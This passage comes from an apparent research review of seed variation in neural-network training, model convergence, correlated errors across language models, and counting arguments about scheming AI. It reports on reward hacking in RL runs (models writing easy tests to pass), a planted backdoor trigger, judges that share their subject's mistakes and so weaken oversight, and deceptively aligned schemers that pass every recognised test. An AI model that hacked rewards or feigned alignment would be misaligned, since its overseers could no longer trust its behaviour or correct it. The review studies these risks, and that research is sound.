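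The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the deeper pair has many more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each caption goes with the wrong picture, repeat the whole search over layers, and do this many times. They set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score *s* becomes a calibrated score of (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large models scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50. After calibration, the large pair scores lower than the small pair, at 0.10 compared with 0.14.

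Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and afterwards they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall layout.

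### Which items are close, and how close

CKA and the local shared-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items and accounts for how similar they are, while the shared-neighbour score covers only close pairs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. Its global measure connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models have in common, regardless of their length.

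After the same kind of calibration, this global agreement also rose with model capability. Its rank correlation with the local score across model pairs was 0.968. Part of that correlation arises because the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, which makes more than half of its links local. The measure is therefore weaker evidence about overall layout than its name suggests.

You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two models' distances diverged, and steadily increased the penalty for differences. A 10% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 0.91 at the most tolerant setting, 0.39 at the next, and less than 0.0001 at the third. The local measure kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings.

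Stricter weights necessarily lower the score, so it is more informative that the score's increase with model capability also flattened out. Larger models agreed more about which items were close to each other, but this trend was much weaker when the score also required agreement on how close the items were.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Wu and Khosla point out that this doesn't contradict the calibrated results, because they measured how well two given models agree at each range of distances, not how agreement changes as models grow. Distances among close sentences also vary less, so small disagreements may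 lower the correlation among them more.

They also tested which features of a sentence the agreement depends on. When they swapped the roles in one model's sentences, changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", the agreement hardly changed, so it came mostly from the shared words. Adding or removing a negation reduced the agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Lists of made-up words still gave a correlation of 0.31. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, the seed strongly affected whether a copy could tell who visited whom, and this kind of agreement would be of little use for detecting such differences.

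### Similarity on problems that models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found that their representations were more alike on the questions most of them got wrong. Average CKA, a measure of representational similarity, was 0.897 on questions that at most four models answered correctly and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. If models converged because they were learning the truth about the world, we would expect them to be most alike on the questions they get right.

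The gap was large for science and misconceptions, almost zero for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematical problems allow fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

In another comparison, models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 and trained ones had 0.612, so training made the models less alike by this measure. Untrained networks can score high because they still pass on information about the words they receive, and all the networks received the same questions. The Pythia models likewise made very similar predictions before they had learned anything. A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same networks would score with no training.

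Usama and Chang did not calibrate their CKA scores for width, and they compared models with large representations on only about 200 questions in each difficulty group. By the *d*/*n* rule, chance similarity could be high. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which width affects much less, showed the same pattern. It was higher on hard questions (65%) than on easy ones (58%), and higher for untrained models (59%) than for trained ones (44%).

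They also found that models were much more alike in earlier layers than in later ones. CKA was 0.875 before the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. The models have different vocabularies, so their last layers would have to differ somewhat anyway. Even so, similar processing of a question in the early layers doesn't mean two models arrive at their answers in the same way.

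### Shared mistakes

Researchers can compare models' answers without choosing a measure for internal activity, but they must correct for accuracy, since more accurate models agree more often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two research groups published large comparisons of language models in 2025, each using a different correction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would predict:

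CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement assumes that the models' mistakes are independent and that each wrong option is equally likely. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option, but it can also be computed from their final choices alone.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. Here is how both corrections work for two made-up pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 questions with four options:

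| | Two models with 90% accuracy | Two models with 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 320 |
| Only one right | 100 | 360 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 30 | 192 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 128 |
| Observed agreement | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Expected agreement | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| CAPA | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Same answer when both wrong | 60% | 60% |

For the first pair, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 plus a third of 0.1 × 0.1, or 81.3%. CAPA is therefore (0.880 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.36. The accurate pair's uncorrected agreement is far higher than the other pair's, mostly because its models are more accurate. Kim's measure gives both pairs the same score because, unlike CAPA, it ignores whether the models tend to fail on the same questions.

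Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA, which measures how much two models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies would predict, rose strongly with accuracy on both of the tests they used. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in two public collections of test results. Among the 349 models in one collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Among the 71 models in the other, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models also made more similar errors when rating how well résumés fitted job descriptions, so the trend isn't limited to multiple-choice tests.

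Neither correction fully accounts for the questions themselves. Some questions have one very tempting wrong option, and these may make up a larger share of accurate models' remaining mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake, which would also affect accurate models most. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably explains little of the trend, but this finding doesn't address errors in the answer key.

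Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another's work. In the 90% pair, the first model makes 100 mistakes, and the second makes 30 of the same ones. If the second model judged answers by comparing them with its own, it would accept all 30. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it would accept about three. Kim and colleagues found this effect in real models. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

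### What makes the mistakes similar

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each of several factors relates to shared mistakes, holding the others constant. In the collection of 349 models, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to how often two models chose the same wrong answer, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5.0 points. In the collection of 71 models, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. More accurate models therefore tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

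The effect of size is harder to isolate because larger models have usually also trained on more data and are more accurate. Models of similar size made more similar mistakes, but neither study compared models that differed only in size.

Shared training data could explain much of the trend, since many developers train on the same public text and better models may have learned more of it. Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlap in training data and tasks causes some of the similarity between representations. Neither Goel's group nor Kim's measured how much their models' training data overlapped.

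Some models from different developers may also be related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. If many developers build on each other's models or train on their outputs, comparing models from different developers partly means comparing models with a common origin.

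Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the trend, which Goel and colleagues found was more pronounced in instruction-tuned models. This may be because developers use similar examples of good answers, or answers written by the same few models. The analysis was preliminary, though, and did not compare each model before and after tuning. Changing the architecture may not make mistakes much more varied, because a few models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, showed no clear increase in variety.

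### Different developers and different seeds

Models from different developers differ in data, design and fine-tuning as well as in seed. If two of them still agree on some behaviour, two runs of a single developer's recipe would probably agree on it at least as much, so strong similarity between developers' models is some evidence that the seed matters little for that behaviour. We can infer almost nothing about seeds from weak similarity, since any of the other differences could cause it.

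An increase in similarity with capability is even harder to interpret. Suppose two developers' small models disagree on 30% of questions and their large models on 20%, while two runs of the same recipe with different seeds disagree on 15% at either size. The developers' large models are more alike than their small ones, perhaps because their data and methods are too, but changing the seed has the same effect at both sizes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may push models towards similar designs.

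Published models are also a selected sample. A developer that trains several versions will probably release one that did well in testing and discard failed runs, so published models can vary less than the full set of models that training produces. Comparing one model from each of many developers would also be a poor way to find a rare outcome, such as the one maze agent in 512 that preferred the white gem.

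Most of these comparisons also use tests with one right answer, so they provide little evidence about inputs for which the training data favour no particular answer.

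## The argument that frontier training is less underdetermined, premise by premise

Researchers can't afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times, so any estimate of how much its training leaves open has to extrapolate from smaller experiments. The argument that frontier training is less underdetermined than those experiments suggest has four premises:

1. Scale and pretraining reduce the variation between seeds in the models that researchers have tested.
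2. This trend continues up to the size of frontier models.
3. The reduction survives the later stages of training, including long reinforcement learning.
4. The variation that researchers measure is the variation that matters.

If one of these premises is false, frontier models might still vary little between seeds, but experiments on small models would give us much less reason to think so.

### The models tested so far

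The best evidence that scale and pretraining reduce variation comes from tests on familiar inputs. Wide networks with different starting weights give nearly the same outputs, larger Pythia models make more similar predictions at the end of pretraining than smaller ones do, and fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share many of their mistakes.

The main objection is that fine-tuned copies of the same model can still differ widely on unfamiliar inputs. 100 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped. Larger size didn't clearly reduce variation between fine-tuning seeds either, since copies of the largest BERT disagreed slightly more often than copies of the smallest. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that variation shrinks on familiar inputs and wherever the data clearly favour one solution. This premise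 supports few conclusions about inputs for which the training data don't determine the model's behaviour.

### The gap in size

The most detailed comparisons of pretraining seeds stop at models with 410 million weights, the largest size in van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs. Researchers have repeated larger runs, but often only to check another experiment's result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-weight model. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares training methods at sizes up to 3.1 billion weights, mostly with three seeds per setting.

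| Repeated pretraining runs | Weights in the largest model | Seeds | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues, 2025 | 410 million | 10 | Scores, answers and internal activity |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 datasets | Which requests models refuse |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 2026 | 3 billion | 3 | Test scores |
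| *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, 2026 | 3.1 billion | 3 | Loss under different training methods |
| Madaan and colleagues, 2024 | 7 billion | 10 | Test scores |

The 2026 study of training methods calls such repeats "uncommon at this scale" and cites two other 2026 comparisons, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, in which each method was run once. Frontier companies may have repeated larger runs without publishing the results.

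Companies often keep the size of their frontier models secret, but a policy proposal allows a rough estimate. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that companies release small stand-ins for their frontier models, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. Their example stand-in has 8 billion weights, which implies frontier models with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion. That is 390 to 3,900 times as many as in the largest model whose training van der Wal's group repeated, and 23 to 230 times as many as in the 7-billion-weight models.

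The gap in computation is even larger, because pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Madaan's group trained each model on 210 billion tokens. A model with 100 times as many weights, trained on 100 times as many tokens, would need about 10,000 times as much computation.

### Reasons to expect the trend to continue or break

The averaging argument for wide networks has no upper size limit, which is the best reason to expect the trend to continue. Greater width doesn't remove the effect of data order, but large training runs can reduce that too, because each step averages over a larger batch of examples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* suggests this as a reason its main result held across seeds. In experiments on small image networks, Kwok and colleagues found that quadrupling the batch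 size made training more stable. However, the Adam optimizer and a penalty on large weights, both common in language-model training, each made it less stable.

The main objection is that variation between runs may not fall steadily as models grow. When Chang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data from different pretraining seeds, the correlation between their patterns of refusal was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, runs became less alike as networks approached the size at which about half of them succeeded, and more alike beyond it. A frontier model can do things that smaller models can't, and it may be close to the size at which only about half of runs learn some of these skills. If so, its newest abilities could depend heavily on the seed even though its older ones no longer do.

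### Kirk's inference from unfinished pretraining

Pretraining might also stabilise frontier models less than it stabilises small ones. Kirk (2023) argued in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning the largest language models should be path-dependent, with different seeds producing models that generalise differently. Kirk reasoned that fine-tuned copies of small language models pretrained close to convergence, the point where further training hardly lowers the loss, tend to share a basin and use similar mechanisms, while copies of models that stopped further from convergence often don't. The argument applies to the largest models because they pass through their data only once and stop far from convergence.

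In Kirk's proposed mechanism, pretraining gives a model many features that could be useful for a new task. After enough pretraining, one set of features is clearly the most predictive, so every fine-tuning run uses it. With less pretraining, several sets are about equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on chance. This is the same idea as the colour and shape example, with the length of pretraining determining how much more predictive one feature is than the others.

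As indirect evidence, Kirk contrasted BERT, whose fine-tuned copies often have loss barriers between them, with RoBERTa and T5, which trained for longer. Kirk also cited an early RLHF project that trained its reward model, which scores answers, with 3 to 10 different seeds and kept the best version. Choosing among seeds improved performance, so the seed must have mattered. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours, called its conclusions speculative, and said that experiments could test them.

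Part of this evidence is weaker than Kirk thought. Kirk believed that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa were linearly connected, but Juneja and colleagues found barriers between them about as large as those between fine-tuned copies of BERT.

The later results of Kwok and colleagues also conflict with Kirk's reasoning. If more pretraining made fine-tuning more consistent, the barriers between fine-tuned copies should fall as pretraining continues. They fell for small image networks, but longer pretraining sometimes raised them for BERT and OLMo-1B.

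Kirk could still be right that fine-tuning a frontier model is path-dependent, but for a different reason, such as models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. Kirk's practical advice is more doubtful. Kirk suggested pretraining closer to convergence to make fine-tuning consistent, and predicted that LLaMA, a smaller model trained on more data, would give more consistent results than GPT-3. Kwok's results suggest that the extra data could have the opposite effect, but they come from only two runs per setting on small models, so they don't settle which is right.

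### Small stand-ins for frontier models

Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal depends on small models being informative about large ones. A company would train a small stand-in on the same data and objectives as its frontier model, then train it further to copy the frontier model's outputs. The company would publish the stand-in within three months of deploying the frontier model, so that outside researchers could look for safety problems and develop fixes that carry over to the frontier model.

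Upadhyay's group argues that findings should carry over from small models to larger ones because models' representations become more similar as the models grow, and because abilities improve smoothly with size. They also cite direct tests. In one, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models. In a model with half a billion weights, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They then trained a small network to translate that direction for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. In both larger models, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%.

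This shows that a fix developed on a small model can work on a somewhat larger one when both have the same known problem, but not that a small model will develop the same problems as a large one without anyone planting them. The stand-in would also have its own pretraining seed, and training it to copy the large model's outputs may not make it behave like the large model on unfamiliar inputs. When Yang and Park trained poor networks to copy a good network's predictions, they barely improved at generalising.

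### Repeating reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own answers, so a chance difference early in training can reinforce itself. Suppose a model can solve a set of problems by method A or method B, and chooses between them by drawing a ticket from a jar that starts with one ticket for each. After each attempt, the ticket goes back in the jar, along with another of the same kind if the method succeeded. If both methods always succeed, the share of A tickets eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If A succeeds more often than B, A takes over in almost every run.

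This leaves out most of how real RL works, but it shows why the seed should matter most when the reward doesn't distinguish between two solutions. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes something like the second case in models with 150 million weights. Before RL, one model wrote 62% of its mathematical solutions in one style and 28% in another. The less common style took over during the first pass through the training problems. When the pretraining data contained twice as much of the more common style, that style took over instead, and the model did worse. In most runs, the style that took over was the one that worked best after pretraining.

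Several studies repeated RL on larger models. The models learned to do machine-learning development with tools in *MLToolBench* (2026), to write programs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), and to answer questions using a search engine in *SD-Search* (2026).

| Study | Weights | Seeds | Standard deviation between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench*, familiar tasks | 35 billion | 3 | 0.6 or 1.0, depending on the RL method |
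| *MLToolBench*, unfamiliar tasks | 35 billion | 3 | 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 |

These results are the best evidence that consistency survives RL. The scores were close, even on the unfamiliar tasks, and the programming runs lasted 6,000 steps. In the search study, the RL runs varied only slightly more than runs of a supervised method.

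Three runs are too few to estimate the true spread precisely, however. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.0 from three runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 6.3. The smaller spread at 32 billion weights could therefore be partly due to chance. Each study also trained on one kind of task, whereas companies use RL for many kinds at once. The studies also mainly reported how often the models succeeded.

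### When runs start to cheat

The timing of a change in behaviour can vary much more than these scores do. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. In one of their coding exercises, a model could write its own easy test and get full reward for passing it. They collected 325 RL runs. Their main evaluation used a model with 4 billion weights and eight training recipes, with ten seeds per recipe. For each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

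This step varied considerably between seeds. When Deng's group split a recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the two medians differed by about 24% on average. We calculate that, if the times are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation across runs is nearly 40% of the typical time.

Such differences matter even if every run would eventually start hacking. If hacking takes over at step 150 with one seed and step 250 with another, a developer who stops both runs at step 200 gets one model that mostly cheats and one that mostly doesn't.

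The spread was fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then gave it the larger model's behaviour before RL. It predicted the larger model's median time to within about 11%. This supports using small models as stand-ins, at least for estimating the range of outcomes in a similar task, but a developer can't use them to predict the outcome of a particular run.

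More pretraining can make RL more reliable, at least early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a model with a billion weights at different points in its pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, two RL runs with different seeds earned nearly identical rewards during training, but only one made the model much better at new word problems. By 10 billion tokens, this sensitivity to the seed had disappeared.

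### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

RL also seems to leave many weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same even after more than 8,000 RL steps.

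They also trained one 8-billion-weight model twice, with different random seeds, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each run changed about 36.7% of the weights. If the runs had changed weights at random, about 36.7% of those changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual figure was 60.5%, so the shared start partly determined which weights changed.

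In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding can make weights look unchanged. Models often store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes are lost. When the group raised the learning rate, most of the apparently fixed weights began to change. But they confirmed that RL runs from the same model change similar sets of weights, by comparing five runs that started from one 1.5-billion-weight model and used different data and methods. In one part of the network, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

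Overlap of this kind is weak evidence that the runs behave alike, because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Even the distance between two sets of weights may be weak evidence. It hardly predicted the height of the loss barrier in the fine-tuned language models that Kwok and colleagues tested.

### What the tests leave out

The strongest argument for relying on the measured variation is that different kinds of variation might shrink together. If two training runs agree on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and unfamiliar tasks, they probably agree on much that nobody tested. Developers also design tests around what people use models for, so agreement on those tests has practical value.

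The main objection is that tests cover only what the tester thought to measure, and how much the seed matters often depends on the measure. In the three runs with 3 billion weights, the average test score varied by only half a point, but scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. The study tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial data improved the model's grammar. This stage appeared to lower the grammar score with one seed and raise it with another.

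Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the seed affected accuracy more than any change they made to the data or training recipe. They would have found no effect of the seed if they had measured only the language and length of their models' reasoning. Published results can also leave out failed runs. Bansal and colleagues found that RL from some early checkpoints worked with only some seeds. Their main results for those checkpoints show the successful runs, though they say so and describe the failures.

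Averages can also hide large differences on rare inputs. Suppose two models agree on all but one in 100,000 requests, where they differ in an important way. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of missing the difference. A service that handles a billion requests a day would receive about 10,000 of these requests daily.

The number of runs also limits what researchers can rule out. If a behaviour appears in none of three runs, it could occur with up to 63% of seeds, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten runs, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 runs. These limits assume that the researchers would recognise the behaviour if it appeared, which requires testing the inputs that trigger it.

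## What a smaller reachable set does to counting arguments

A schemer behaves well in training and on any test it recognises as one, so researchers can't simply train a model with many seeds and count the schemers. Instead, people who estimate the chance of scheming have compared how many schemers and non-schemers would do well in training. How far a smaller reachable set weakens such an estimate depends on the estimate's assumptions about how training picks among solutions.

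### The strict and the hazy argument

Carlsmith illustrates the first premise of the counting argument with a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training scores its behaviour. To do well, a non-schemer has to want gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself, whereas a schemer can want almost anything in the longer term. According to the strict counting argument, this imbalance alone makes it likely that training will produce a schemer.

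Carlsmith describes two assumptions that could justify this last step. The first is that training is equally likely to produce any model that does well. The second is that training favours some of these models, but we don't know which, so we treat each as equally likely to be favoured. If 990 of 1,000 compatible solutions are schemers, both assumptions give a 99% chance of a schemer. Under the first assumption, new seeds keep giving new solutions, but under the second, every seed could lead to the same solution, and we would still be 99% confident that it was a schemer.

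Carlsmith doubts both assumptions, because training may favour schemers or non-schemers as a group. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Strong selection can also outweigh a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps would be enough to reach a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith made up the 2¹⁰⁰, and the example works only if training selects against schemers.

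The hazy counting argument has a weaker conclusion, which is that scheming deserves substantial weight. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, and the conclusion follows unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them all. The count still matters. For example, Carlsmith takes less seriously the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals would lead to that. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument informal and unprincipled, but finds it more convincing than the strict one.

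### A parody about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's response to Carlsmith, uses an argument of the same form as his to reach a conclusion known to be false. A network that generalises has to answer new questions correctly, while one that overfits, or merely memorises its training examples, can answer them in any way. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by this argument training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

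One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million chance of answering at least half of the other problems correctly, yet real networks trained on this task do generalise.

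The parody also implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted properly for width.

Large networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained the ordinary way on the same task scored 98.5%. Many of the bad solutions were close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training did not reach them. The compatible set therefore contains a huge number of bad solutions outside the reachable set, as Mingard and colleagues also found with handwritten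 digits.

This is strong evidence against treating training as a random draw from possible functions, but much weaker evidence about schemers. A schemer does its tasks well on new examples, so it doesn't overfit in this sense, and training's bias against memorising need not be a bias against scheming.

### The dispute about indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Schemers get a third of the probability if we divide models into those whose goal is to help, those whose goal is to please and those that scheme, but nearly all of it if we divide models by their exact goals.

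The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes repairing the principle by applying it only to whatever explains the other facts. The counting argument might then work if a model had a separate "goal slot" that determined its behaviour, since we could spread our probability evenly over possible goals. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is usually just a summary of how a system behaves. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than building it from separate, reusable parts, so a separate goal slot is unlikely.

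Belrose and Pope also argue that a model could have an internal objective without scheming to achieve it. For example, a hospital program might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The program would have found this plan by exploiting a flaw in the classifier, not by plotting against the hospital. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

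Carlsmith replied in the comments on their essay that counting can fail in one case without being worthless. Suppose a city has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and Bob played golf last weekend. Counting would have led us to guess, wrongly, that he went to the cinema. But if the city also has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would still be strange to feel sure that Bob didn't eat Chinese food. And if one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems reasonable to start with a low probability that any particular resident is guilty. Carlsmith thinks critics of indifference need to explain why such reasoning works in these cases but not for schemers.

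Carlsmith also asked what we can infer from the absence of overfitting about which solutions training favours. It is evidence against scheming only if it shows that training favours some property that schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers are simpler than non-schemers.

Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two other candidates. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to take power. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which may make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The second point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can spread a long chain over many tokens. The first is more promising, but a model can learn to respond sharply to a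 subtle cue if training rewards it.

### Functions, programs or weights

Evan Hubinger raised a different objection in the same discussion. He accepts that the parody fails but thinks it wrongly counts functions, meaning every possible pattern of answers, instead of the ways of implementing them.

If we choose each bit of a program at random, we have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of writing one that needs 20 particular bits to work and ignores everything after them. If a program that draws a straight line through some points needs 20 bits, and one that memorises each point needs 40, we are about a million times more likely to write the line program. The parody counts every way the memoriser could behave on new points, but leaves out all the ways to fill in the unused bits after the line program. If we count programs instead, we should expect networks to generalise.

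Hubinger then applies this method to scheming. Suppose it takes *a* bits to specify the goal the developers intended, *l* bits to specify that a model has some long-term goal, and *b* more bits to choose a particular one. If almost any choice of those *b* bits gives a goal that leads to scheming, only the first *l* bits matter for the count.

With made-up values of *a* = 30, *l* = 20 and *b* = 15, a particular schemer goal takes *l* + *b* = 35 bits, compared with 30 for the intended goal. But random programs specify some schemer goal with probability 1 in 2²⁰ and the intended goal with probability 1 in 2³⁰, so schemers are 1,024 times as common. Which is more common depends on whether *l* is smaller than *a*, and nobody has measured either number. Another participant pointed out that the argument also assumes there is only one non-deceptive goal, although many goals might be close enough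 to the reward to do equally well.

Belrose and Pope's side objected that this method isn't indifferent, because it gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, and that trained networks are nothing like randomly written programs. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The example was meant to show that a counting argument can be consistent with what we know about generalisation, not to describe real networks accurately.

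Both sides were more comfortable with counting weight settings. Hubinger would be happy to count them but thinks researchers don't understand networks well enough. One critic noted that using the actual distribution of starting weights removes the need for the principle of indifference, because we can measure how often each kind of network occurs.

| What we count | What the count predicts about overfitting | What it implies about schemers |
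|---|---|---|
| Functions | Nearly all networks overfit, which is false | Schemers are likely if they outnumber non-schemers, but the method is unreliable |
| Programs | Short general rules beat memorising | Depends on whether having some long-term goal takes fewer bits than having the intended one |
| Weight settings | Small networks mostly generalise, as observed | Unknown, because nobody can tell which settings produce schemers |

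In Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment, random draws of weights favoured largely the same few solutions as training did. This supports counting weight settings, at least for small networks, and means such a count can predict a very small reachable set. If training always reached similar solutions, that would rule out counting arguments that treat every function as equally likely, but not all counting arguments.

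### Hubinger's two cases

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that deception is the most likely result whether training has high or low path dependence, meaning whether the final model depends heavily on the details of the training run or hardly at all. The talk assumes that training is demanding enough that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well. It then compares three kinds of model:

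- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else, and does what the developers want so that training won't change it.

With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which of these is easiest for training to reach. Hubinger imagines a model that starts with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is usually on the right. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these proxies before it learned much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because improving a proxy soon helps less and less, while learning about the world remains useful.

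The corrigible model needs an accurate pointer to what the developers want. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which usually works but fails if that thing isn't its mother. Training would have to correct many such mistakes one at a time.

A single change, turning its existing proxies into long-term goals, is enough to make the model deceptive. It then has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards, so its performance improves at once. Its goals no longer affect its score, so training puts little pressure on them to change.

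If path dependence is low, every training run finds the same kind of solution, so the outcome depends on which kind training favours overall. Hubinger considers two biases that bear on this. A bias towards simple algorithms favours deception if the intended goal is complicated, because a schemer can have a very simple long-term goal. A bias towards algorithms that need little computation works against deception, because a schemer has to spend computation working out that it should play along.

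Hubinger expects training to favour simplicity over minimal computation. The evidence is that networks just large enough to fit their training data often generalise worst, which suggests that minimising computation is a poor way to get a capable model. This evidence is indirect, because we can infer little from a network's size about how much extra reasoning a schemer would need.

A very small reachable set most resembles the low-path-dependence case. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking that this case describes real training, and still expects deception. If a network always learns colour instead of shape, its consistency doesn't help a developer who wanted shape.

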